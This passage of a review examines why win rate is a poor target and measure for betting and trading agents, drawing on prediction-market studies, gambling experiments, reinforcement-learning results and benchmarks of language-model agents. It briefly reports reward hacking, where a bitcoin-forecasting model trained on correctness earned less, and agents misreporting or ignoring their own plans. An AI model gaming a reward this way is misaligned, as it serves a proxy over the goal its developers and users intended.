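Favourites can also be overpriced at particular times. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on which of several ranges would contain the day's highest temperature in each of ten cities. From December 2025 to May 2026, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced during the last 12 hours before the day's peak. Six hours before the peak, they won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Traders seem to have become too confident once most of the other ranges looked unlikely.

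Qiu and Qiu then tested two betting rules on data from July 2026. The first was to buy No against these expensive favourites in the final 12 hours, and the second was to buy No against longshots priced at 10 cents or less, 30 to 48 hours before the peak.

| | No against favourites | No against longshots |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 184 | 11,924 |
| Win rate | 20.7% | 97.8% |
| Return before fees | +55% | −0.13% |
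| Return after fees | +51% | −0.23% |
| 95% confidence interval, after fees | +2% to +103% | −0.47% to +0.03% |

The rule with the lower win rate made far more money. Buying No against a longshot is the same as buying a heavy favourite, so an agent scored on win rate would trade much like the rule that won 97.8% of the time. That rule made a small loss over nearly 12,000 trades. The loss could be due to chance, because the interval includes zero, but there was no sign of a profit.

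The 51% gain is much less certain. It rests on about 38 winning trades in one month, and several trades could depend on the same day's temperature. Qiu and Qiu also assumed that the agent could buy at the average traded price, without paying the spread or running out of contracts. They say their results do not show that anyone could have earned a profit.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found no such overpricing in weather markets as a whole, where favourites gained 0.50% by market and 0.03% by dollar. The two studies are compatible, since Qiu and Qiu examined only one kind of weather market, and mostly prices below 90 cents. An agent that backs favourites might do well for most of the day and badly in the last few hours, and its win rate would combine both periods.

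### The win rates of individual accounts

Ordinary traders on Polymarket had a higher win rate than automated accounts but lost money because they bought later and at worse prices. BeInCrypto attributes this finding to Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego.

Win rate still influences whose trades people copy. Polymarket's transactions are public, and several services track accounts with good records for customers to copy. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) reports that these services typically select accounts by past win rate, total profit and trading activity, but do not always publish their criteria. Without the criteria, a customer cannot tell what a displayed win rate means. For example, a service that counted only positions sold or redeemed for cash would leave out many losses, because traders have no reason to redeem worthless contracts.

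Jia and Sun publish their own definition of win rate. They combine all of an account's trades on an event and count a win if the outcome it backed happened. Events count only once they have an official result, so an open position that has lost nearly all its value does not lower the win rate before then, but the owner cannot avoid the loss by leaving the position open. An account that buys at 50 cents and sells at 55 makes a profit, but Jia and Sun still count the event as a loss if the contract later expires worthless.

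The definition of a candidate for "smart money" still ignores price. An account must have been right in at least 65% of its events over 180 days, with a minimum of 20 events. It must also have made a profit, with total gains at least 1.2 times its total losses. Similar but slightly looser conditions apply to the last 90 days.

These conditions can favour an unskilled account over a profitable one, as three hypothetical accounts show. Assume that each makes 20 independent bets of equal size over the 180 days and holds them to settlement, and that the other conditions don't apply. An unskilled account that buys fairly priced contracts at 90 cents has a 27% chance of qualifying, which requires exactly one loss. With two losses it only breaks even, and with none the ratio of gains to losses is undefined, so Jia and Sun do not admit it automatically. An unskilled account that buys at 50 cents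 has a 13% chance. An account that buys contracts like L and earns an average return of 20% has less than a 1% chance, because it would need to win 13 of its 20 bets.

The accounts that Jia and Sun selected give mixed evidence of this effect. Of the 587 whose prices they could assess, 40% preferred to buy at high prices and only 5% at low prices. But purchases at 90 cents or more made up 11.2% of all the selected accounts' purchases, close to the 10.5% that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found across Polymarket. Both findings can be true because a few extremely active accounts can dominate a count of purchases. Without the same breakdown for accounts that failed the test, we cannot tell how much of the preference for high prices came from the win-rate condition.

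Copying a selected account also raises the purchase price. In 283 simulated purchases, Jia and Sun's copying program paid a median of one cent more per contract than the account it followed. On a 96-cent contract, that cuts the possible gain from 4 cents to 3 and raises the break-even win rate from 96% to 97%. The extra cent is more than the average gain on Polymarket favourites, so a follower could match the original account's win rate and still lose money.

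A win rate would be much more informative if it were displayed next to the average price the account had paid. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) makes this comparison for traders who made more than 100 trades in election markets. Those who traded on both sides paid prices that implied a win rate of 51.4% and won 50.7% of the time, so their prices were roughly fair. Those who traded on only one side paid prices that implied a win rate of 51.0% and won 59.6% of the time. These traders had mostly backed the winning side of a single election, so the gap of nearly nine points cannot show whether they were skilled or lucky.

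## Controlled experiments on people and on learning agents

*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) trained the same card-playing program twice, once to win games and once to score points. When the two versions played each other, the one trained to win took 56% of the games but finished behind on points. Market data cannot provide this kind of evidence, because researchers cannot change what a market's bettors are trying to achieve.

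The results from experiments on people are more mixed. People often favour the option more likely to win, but the strength of this preference depends on how they encounter the choice, and many turn down a likely win when they can see that it also risks a large loss.

### Choosing a bet and naming its price

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. The students first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

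Many students chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. These answers are inconsistent, because someone who would rather play one bet should also put the higher price on it.

The same researchers repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer and players who staked their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972). The 44 players completed 53 games, nearly all with chips worth 5 or 10 cents. The last column of the table covers the casino bets that made money on average.

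| | Students naming selling prices | Students naming buying prices | Students playing for money | Casino players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 | 44 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 | 10 |
| Chose the likelier win | 51% | 53% | 57% | 47% |
| Of those choices, priced the bigger prize higher | 83% | 51% | 56% | 81% |
| Of the other choices, priced the likelier win higher | 6% | 27% | 11% | 10% |

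These experiments show that the chance of winning matters more when people compare two bets than when they price one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price an attractive bet start from the prize and then reduce it too little to allow for the chance of losing. The experiments do not show a general preference for a high win rate, because people chose the likelier win only about half the time.

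The students were also inaccurate when asked for prices. In the first experiment, their selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the big-prize bets and 7 cents below it for the bets more likely to win.

Possible losses influenced the choices too. In the experiment with 49 pairs, students chose the bet that was more likely to win 73% of the time when the other bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the other bet had the smaller one. The size of the prizes had almost no effect on which bet students chose, although it affected the prices they set for the bets.

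Careless answers cannot explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated how often random mistakes would produce each kind of reversal. With the best fit to their data, the two kinds should have been equally common. But in the first experiment, one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%.

They also interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything even then. The exploitation works on a student who values the big-prize bet at $5 and the likelier win at $4, but would rather play the likelier win. Someone could sell that student the big-prize bet for $5, swap it for the likelier win, and buy that back for $4, leaving the student with no bet and a dollar less.

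The casino game also included bets that lost money on average, some of which closely resemble contract F. In one pair, both bets lost an average of 7 chips. One had a 10 in 12 chance of winning 11 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 97. The other had a 5 in 12 chance of winning 7 and a 7 in 12 chance of losing 17. Players could see the large loss on a screen in front of them, and they chose the bet that won more often in only 32% of the 348 cases that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed.

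However, the analysis left out 182 of the 530 cases, mainly because the player had treated one bet in the pair as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid. Depending on what players chose in those cases, the true share who picked the likelier win could be anywhere from 21% to 55%. Many players saw the danger in a bet like F, but in 134 of the omitted cases, about a quarter of the full 530, the player put a positive value on the bet that usually won, even though it lost money on average.

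### Picking favourites against a point spread

Bookmakers use a point spread to handicap the stronger team so that each side of the bet has about an even chance. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, give the example of a basketball game in which the Toronto Raptors are favoured by 10 points over the Orlando Magic. A bet on the Raptors wins only if they win by more than 10 points, while a bet on the Magic wins if the Magic lose by fewer than 10 or win the game.

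The spread therefore plays the same role in a bet on a team as the price does in buying a contract. A bettor who considers only which team will win ignores the spread, much as an agent that maximises win rate ignores the price.

Simmons and Nelson (*Intuitive Confidence*, 2006) suggest that people back favourites against the spread because the likely winner comes to mind easily, and that ease makes them confident. According to Walker and colleagues' summary of the experiments, people who felt sure which team would win tended to back it even against a spread they had set themselves, while those who were less sure had no consistent preference. Larger published spreads made people less likely to choose the favourite, so they did not ignore the spread entirely.

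In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) studied fans who bet more than $20,000 in total over a season of American professional football, against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The fans still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew that the spreads were unfair to favourites. The bias grew as the season went on, which Simmons and colleagues connect with how the fans explained their successes and failures. A fan who credits intuition for wins but blames losses on something else will trust intuition more over time.

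Asking fans to estimate the difference in points between the two teams, rather than to pick a side against the spread, removed the bias from their collective predictions and made them more accurate.

The experiment shows that bettors can drift towards favourites even when the scoring gives them no reason to. Spread bets normally pay the same on either side, so picking favourites at a bad spread lowers both win rate and profit, and these fans were not trading one for the other. An evaluator who finds an agent buying too many favourites should therefore not assume that the score is the cause.

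Walker and colleagues found a similar preference among 248 people recruited online. Each person predicted 11 of 44 past basketball games, using the two unnamed teams' records and scoring averages. They picked the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time. But favourites beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, or 59%, so backing them was not clearly a mistake in this sample. Walker and colleagues reply that people were no more likely to pick the favourite in the games where it did beat the spread. Participants were paid a flat dollar, regardless of how accurate their predictions were.

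### Learning from results instead of stated odds

In all these experiments, people could read the odds, the spread or the teams' records before choosing. Many bettors instead have to learn from outcomes. Haines describes research in which people who learned probabilities from experience acted as if they gave rare events too little weight, whereas people who are told the odds tend to give them too much. Someone who learned about contract F from experience would probably overvalue it, because its large loss is rare.

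Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2024) offer a different explanation, based on seven studies, in *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions*. They note that investors seem to like assets that usually return a little and occasionally return a lot, whereas in many experiments where people learn from experience, they prefer options that usually do slightly better than their average and occasionally do much worse. Olschewski and colleagues argue that people in these experiments are drawn to the frequent winner, the option that comes out ahead most often when they compare the results.

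Contract F is a frequent winner in this sense. If F and L depend on unrelated events, F wins while L loses 61% of the time (0.95 × 0.64). Someone watching both would usually see F do better, although L earns 7 cents more on average.

An example shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose option A pays 1, 2 or 3 dollars in three equally likely situations, and option B pays 2, 3 or 1 in the same situations. Both pay the same amounts equally often, so underweighting rare events gives no reason to prefer either. But B is ahead in two situations out of three, so people who favour frequent winners should choose B.

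Vanunu and Newell challenged this explanation, but Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor (2025) maintain in *Reply to Vanunu and Newell* that the frequent-winner effect is necessary to explain decisions from experience. If they are right, an evaluator who compares two agents' results day by day might come to prefer the one that is ahead on most days, even without calculating a win rate.

### Atari agents that counted rewards

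With learning agents, experimenters can change the target itself. Google DeepMind did this for technical convenience in DQN, a program published in 2015 that learned to play many Atari video games with the same settings. The games award points on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The designers therefore clipped the rewards, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below −1 as −1.

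van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it receives rewards instead of their total. If a developer did the same to a betting agent's profits, measured in cents, every win would count as 1 and every loss as −1, and the agent would buy F and refuse L.

Van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It tracks the typical size of the totals the agent is learning to predict and rescales them, so that one game's large scores do not dominate learning. The agent still learns from the true rewards. The researchers compared it on 57 games with an agent trained on clipped rewards.

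| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | True rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than small pellets. The agent trained on true rewards learned to chase ghosts, and its score rose by 83%.

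But true rewards did not always lead to higher scores. The new agent did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games and worse on the other 25. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame short-sightedness. Both agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for only 37% of its value. Counting rewards happened to steer the clipped agent away from the mothership strategy.

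The new agent differed in its learning method as well as its reward, which weakens the comparison. In Star Gunner it scored lower than random play, which looks more like a failure to learn than a different strategy. The changes in behaviour in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot are therefore better evidence about the reward than the scores alone.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), researchers trained each agent on all the games at once. When they removed the clipping without adding Pop-Art, the agents learned nothing on at least half of the games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) says that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, but that counting rewards suits the design of many Atari games. In van Hasselt and colleagues' results, true rewards helped in Bowling but made the score in Skiing worse, so correcting the target was not always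 enough.

Counting rewards works in many of these games because an agent that collects more of them usually collects more points. When bets have different prices, winning more of them doesn't reliably make an agent more money, as F and L show.

### Rewarding right answers or honest probabilities

Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This resembles win rate, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared it with a reward that also depends on how confident the model says it is. If the model states confidence q, the second reward is

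1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and 0 − q² for a wrong one.

The subtracted term is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. When it does, its average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for right answers is also needed, because a model scored only on the Brier term could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and get a perfect score.

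Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, and also trained separate models on mathematics problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, with answers grouped by confidence.

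| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Six other tests, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other tests, with Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
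| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Both rewards improved accuracy on the subject of the training by about the same amount, but they affected the models' probabilities differently. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

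This kind of confidence would lead a betting agent to buy the same contracts as a win-rate target would. An agent that is certain contract F will win expects to get a dollar for 96 cents. If it is also certain that contract L will lose, it considers L worthless.

The low calibration error of 0.03 makes the second model look better than it is. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, and its Brier score would be 0.24. The second model's score of 0.21 is only slightly better, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only to a limited extent. It remained considerably overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. Of the models trained on mathematics, the one with the Brier term was also slightly less accurate on other subjects, with 50.9% of answers right compared with 52.5% for the other.

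Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. The comparison might seem unfair because the model with the right-or-wrong reward never practised stating its confidence. To check how much the instructions mattered, Damani and colleagues told that model, like the other one, to analyse its uncertainty after answering and then state its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the other model to skip that analysis, its error was still only 0.09.

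A developer could also keep the right-or-wrong reward and train a second model to judge the first one's answers. On HotpotQA this worked nearly as well, with a Brier score of 0.22. On the six other tests it did worse, scoring 0.27 against 0.21.

### The same program trained on wins and on points

The card-playing program DouZero comes closer to betting because its games have stakes. It plays DouDizhu, a Chinese game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two others who play as a team. The side whose player runs out of cards first wins. Each game starts at one point, and the points double whenever someone plays a bomb, such as four cards of the same rank. A bomb beats ordinary combinations, so it can help a player win, but it also doubles the points they lose if their side is beaten.

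Zha and colleagues trained one version with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other with the points it won or lost as its reward. Each learned by playing against itself. The table shows their results averaged over the two sides of the game. DeltaDou is an earlier program that plays about as well as top human players, and the imitation program learned from the games of human experts.

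| Opponent | Win rate, trained on wins | Win rate, trained on points | Points per game, trained on wins | Points per game, trained on points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaDou | 58.6% | 52.5% | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Imitation program | 65.9% | 59.3% | +0.61 | +0.70 |
| Each other | 56.2% | 43.8% | −0.07 | +0.07 |

Against all seven other programs in the study, the version trained on wins had the higher win rate and the version trained on points scored more points. The ranking of the two versions therefore depends on the measure.

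The difference in behaviour matches what is expected from the arithmetic for an agent that ignores stakes. The version trained on wins played bombs aggressively, even in games it went on to lose, because doubling the points did not affect its reward. The version trained on points was much more cautious with bombs.

Training on wins instead of points did little harm, however. The version trained on wins still scored more points than all seven other programs. When Zha and colleagues added the bidding that normally decides who becomes landlord, the version trained on wins averaged 0.315 points per game over 100,000 deals, against 0.323 for the version trained on points. Players of this game usually gain points by winning, so an agent that maximises one will do fairly well at the other. The researchers report only one trained program for each target, and another training run might give a somewhat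 different gap.

DouZero is evidence about how a betting agent might handle stakes, and the Atari agents are evidence about how it might behave if it counted rewards but ignored their size. But a card-playing agent cannot pay more for a likelier win or sell a winning position before the game ends. A more direct test would train the same agent twice on the same contracts at the same prices, once for wins and once for profit, and measure how often each version bought contracts like F, passed over contracts like L, or sold early.

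## Tests of AI agents that bet and trade

Most of the AI agents that researchers tested on betting and trading between 2025 and mid-2026 lost money, and the agent that was right most often frequently did not earn the most. Researchers did not train one copy of an agent to win and another to make a profit in any of these tests, so the results show how far win rate and profit can diverge among real agents, but not how a win-rate target changes an agent's behaviour.

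### Accuracy and returns on Polymarket

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) tested seven language models on Polymarket contracts and collected 36,165 predictions. For each market, a model received the rules, recent news and the offers to buy and sell, all recorded between 6 and 12 February 2026. It could skip the market or name an outcome and state its confidence. If the confidence was above 60%, a program simulated a purchase from the recorded offers, starting with the cheapest, and held the contract to settlement. The accuracy of these predictions therefore equals the win rate.

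Cheng and colleagues calculated returns both with equal stakes and with stakes proportional to the model's confidence. A model with accuracy W and a return of R with equal stakes needed an accuracy of W/(1 + R) to break even at the prices it paid.

| Model | Accuracy | Break-even accuracy | Return, equal stakes | Return, stakes by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 72% | +4.1% | +6.2% |
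| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 56% | +11.1% | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 70% | −15.9% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 72% | −19.4% | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | 63% | −15.3% | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 49% | −12.4% | −9.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | 58% | −26.1% | −25.2% |

Gemini was right far more often than MiMo but earned less, because its winning bets paid less. Trinity lost most of its bets but lost less money than Grok, which won most of its bets. Accuracy was still some guide to returns, since the more accurate model had the higher return in 15 of the 21 possible pairs and the lower return in the other six.

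The two profitable models, MiMo and Gemini, may have been lucky. Some of their gains came from correct bets on longshots that returned more than 1,000%, so the contracts cost about 9 cents or less. The average return per trade was only 0.02 of a standard deviation for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even if each had made 5,100 independent trades, those averages would be about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are much harder to attribute to luck, because their average returns were around a fifth of a standard deviation below zero. A few hundred independent trades would be enough to show a loss of that size.

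Cheng and colleagues told the models to look for underpriced contracts, so a win-rate target did not cause these losses. Overconfidence was a more obvious problem. Each model's average confidence was between 81% and 87%, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 75%. When a model overestimates its chance of winning, many overpriced contracts look cheap.

Each model also labelled its trades by strategy. Gemini labelled 28.5% of its trades "stable yield", and these returned −0.1%. If the label meant buying nearly certain outcomes, as the name suggests, those trades would have raised Gemini's accuracy without adding to its profit.

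### Rewarding correct predictions of bitcoin's price

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, came closer to testing the effect of a target, because they trained an agent to predict correctly and then measured what it earned. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, bitcoin's daily price, trading volume and some standard indicators, and had it predict whether the next day's market would be bullish (rising), bearish (falling) or in consolidation (roughly flat).

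The model first learned from past days labelled with the correct answer. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a check that the answer was in the right format. Damani and colleagues compared this kind of right-or-wrong reward with a Brier-based one.

Training made the model considerably more accurate, but the trained model earned less than the original in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that the most accurate agent returned −14.8%. A fixed rule turned predictions into trades, so the lower return must have come from which days the agent predicted correctly.

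For example, suppose bitcoin rises by 0.5% on each of four days and falls by 6% on the fifth. An agent that predicts a rise every day and buys is right 80% of the time but loses about 4%, while an agent that predicts a fall every day and bets on it is right 20% of the time and gains about 4%. An agent also gets a full point under this reward for correctly predicting a flat day, when it can make little money.

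Jang and colleagues call the result reward hacking, and it fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of the term, with the untrained model as the base policy. But the evidence comes from one small model trading one asset, and the untrained version may have earned more by luck. The comparison also lacks a third version trained on profit, so we cannot tell how much better a profit target would have done on the same data.

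### Winning sales at too low a price

A similar conflict between winning and earning arises when agents sell products. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models act as merchants in a simulated market with 24 customers and three rival sellers that followed fixed rules. In each round, every customer held an auction. The model chose a product design and a price without seeing the other offers, and the customer bought whichever offer was worth most to it after subtracting the price.

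These are sales bids, not wagers. The merchant could not charge less than its costs, so winning a bid never lost it money and carried no tail risk. The equivalent of overpaying for a favourite is charging too little, which wins more customers but earns less from each.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 models, several of them at more than one level of reasoning effort, and told them to maximise total profit over about 79 rounds. Profit had a correlation of 0.99 with average profit per win and 0.88 with win rate.

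| Model and setting | Win rate | Profit per win | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra-high effort | 67.8% | $2.39 | $2,976 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.4% | $1.91 | $2,693 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 77.9% | $1.83 | $2,614 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 77.4% | $1.20 | $1,705 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 61.8% | $0.83 | $941 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 36.2% | $0.40 | $266 |

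The two higher settings of GPT-5.5 both won 77.4% of auctions, but one earned 58% more than the other because it charged more. An evaluator who looked only at win rates would have thought them equally good. The comparison is a little uneven, since the extra-high setting had three runs and the other had ten.

Total profit is roughly the number of auctions multiplied by the win rate and the profit per win. Profit per win varied six-fold between the best and worst models, while the win rate only about doubled, so total profit was bound to correlate more strongly with profit per win. The correlation between win rate and total profit was still high, at 0.88, and the models with the lowest win rates were poor merchants. Win rate was misleading mainly among the better models, which an evaluator would most want to tell apart.

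### A football season with a better target

Giving an agent a better target does not guarantee that it will bet well. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, simulated the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League and asked five language models to make their money grow as much as possible in the long run. After each of the 120 days with matches, the model's reward was

log(bankroll after the bets ÷ bankroll before the bets).

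The sum of these rewards over the season equals the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the starting one. Halving the bankroll lowers the sum by 0.69, doubling it raises the sum by the same amount, and losing everything makes the sum negative infinity. Large losses are therefore penalised heavily, whereas a ruinous bet counts as just one loss in the win rate.

The models started with £220 and could write and run their own forecasting programs. They had match results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and past odds, and received new results after each day's matches. They could bet on either team to win, on a draw, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The odds had an overround of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill would lose about 5% of the money staked. A model could lose a much larger share of its starting bankroll, because it could stake the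 same money many times over a season.

Each model played the season five times. The last column compares the model's probabilities with the market's by log loss, a proper scoring rule that penalises a forecaster more the less probability it gave to what happened. A positive number means the model's probabilities were worse than the market's.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss compared with the market |
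|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost the whole bankroll. Every model estimated probabilities worse than the bookmakers did, and the models with the worst estimates lost the most. The runs used models available in early 2026, so the results are not a guide to what later models can earn.

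Grady and colleagues found that the models misjudged draws or longshots in 22 of the 25 runs. An agent that seeks profit but estimates probabilities poorly tends to bet on the outcomes it has misjudged most. On the first day of one run, Claude's forecasting program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds of 8 implied a 12.5% chance, before allowing for the bookmaker's margin. If the program had been right, the bet would have made an average profit of 221%. Claude staked £17 on Burnley and £11 on two other bets on the match, and lost all three.

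Overestimating draws caused slower losses. In one run, GLM-5 assumed that every match had a 25% chance of ending in a draw, but only 82 of the season's 380 matches did, or about 22%. GLM-5 correctly identified this problem in three reports but never changed the assumption.

Some models also failed to carry out their own plans. In seven runs, a model wrote code to calculate sensible stakes and then did not use it when betting. In one run, Kimi accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match after a series of badly formatted commands. A sound target could not have prevented this mistake, although it would record the cost.

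The run with the highest win rate, 62.3%, was also by Kimi, and it finished with £25 of its original £220. It had been up 70% at its peak, but it stopped using its forecasting program in mid-December and later had trouble operating the betting tools. The rules required at least one bet on every day with matches, and these bets lost much of the remaining money. Ranking the runs by win rate would put this one first, although the high win rate did not cause the collapse.

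GPT-5.4's best run gained 34.1% over the season, but its profit depended on one £8.64 bet at odds of 10, which paid £86.40. If that bet had lost and everything else had stayed the same, the run would have finished with about £209, a small loss. A season is too short to average out wins of this kind. When Grady and colleagues repeatedly resampled Claude's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons made a profit.

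In another run, GPT-5.4 compared its forecasts with the bookmakers' odds and concluded that it could not beat them. It then bet only a penny a day for 60% of the season, which is close to the best an agent can do if it has no edge and must bet.

Grady and colleagues also gave two people a week each to build a forecasting program. One had two years' experience of football modelling and gained 5.1% on 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. The first person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets, so the gain is weak evidence that the task can be done at a profit. Three more runs of Claude are better evidence that the models had room to improve. In these runs, Grady and colleagues gave Claude their experts' list of good practices, and its average loss was 0.7%, compared with 11.2% without the list.

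KellyBench therefore shows that a sound target is not enough when an agent estimates probabilities poorly or cannot follow its own plan. It does not show how models would behave after extensive training on this reward, because Grady and colleagues tested models that had already been trained.

The rule that turns forecasts into bets can also greatly change returns. Besides the two rules described earlier, which lost 10.7% and 55.5%, *Beyond Forecasting* tested three others on the same forecasts. One skipped any bet where the forecast was less than five percentage points above the price, and lost 9.3%. The other two also rejected bets for reasons such as old data or too much money on one event. The one with equal stakes lost 4.7%, while the one that used a cautious version of Kelly staking gained 15.9%.

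That gain came from 42 trades, some of them still open and valued at market prices. The forecasts behind these trades had a Brier score of 0.258 on the events that had settled, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The profit may have come more from a few large, well-placed stakes than from skill at forecasting. An evaluator who compares language models by return should at least give them all the same trading rule.

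### Backing the favourite every time

Always backing the favourite takes no forecasting skill, but it beat all four AI agents in dollar terms in a test on the 2026 men's football World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked the agents to forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before it began. The agents could search the web, and they gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They could also bet up to $100 of imaginary money at real bookmakers' odds.

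| Bettor | Most likely outcome correct | Bets | Bets won | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 73 | 32.9% | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 55 | 50.9% | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 103 | 63.1% | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 104 | 67.3% | +$650 | +10.3% |
| $100 on every favourite | 68.3% | 104 | 68.3% | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

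The assistants agreed about the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the bookmakers'. None had a better Brier score than the market, although Claude and Grok had slightly better log loss.

Claude had the best Brier score of the four assistants, by a tiny margin, but the worst betting results. In 58% of its bets it backed an outcome other than the favourite, and those bets lost 24%. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. On average, its probabilities were about as good as the other assistants', but it bet when they differed from the market's.

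Win rate looks like a good measure in this test, because ranking the four assistants by the share of bets they won gives the same order as ranking them by profit in dollars. Ranking them by return on stakes swaps only ChatGPT and Gemini.

However, the agreement depended on an unusual tournament. Favourites with an implied chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. If favourites had won as often as the odds implied, the $100 bets would have lost roughly $500 because of the bookmaker's margin. About ten extra wins turned that loss into a gain of $1,041. The 10% return has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so 104 matches are too few to show that backing favourites is profitable. The result is also consistent with the small losses that Hegarty and Whelan found over eleven years of football.

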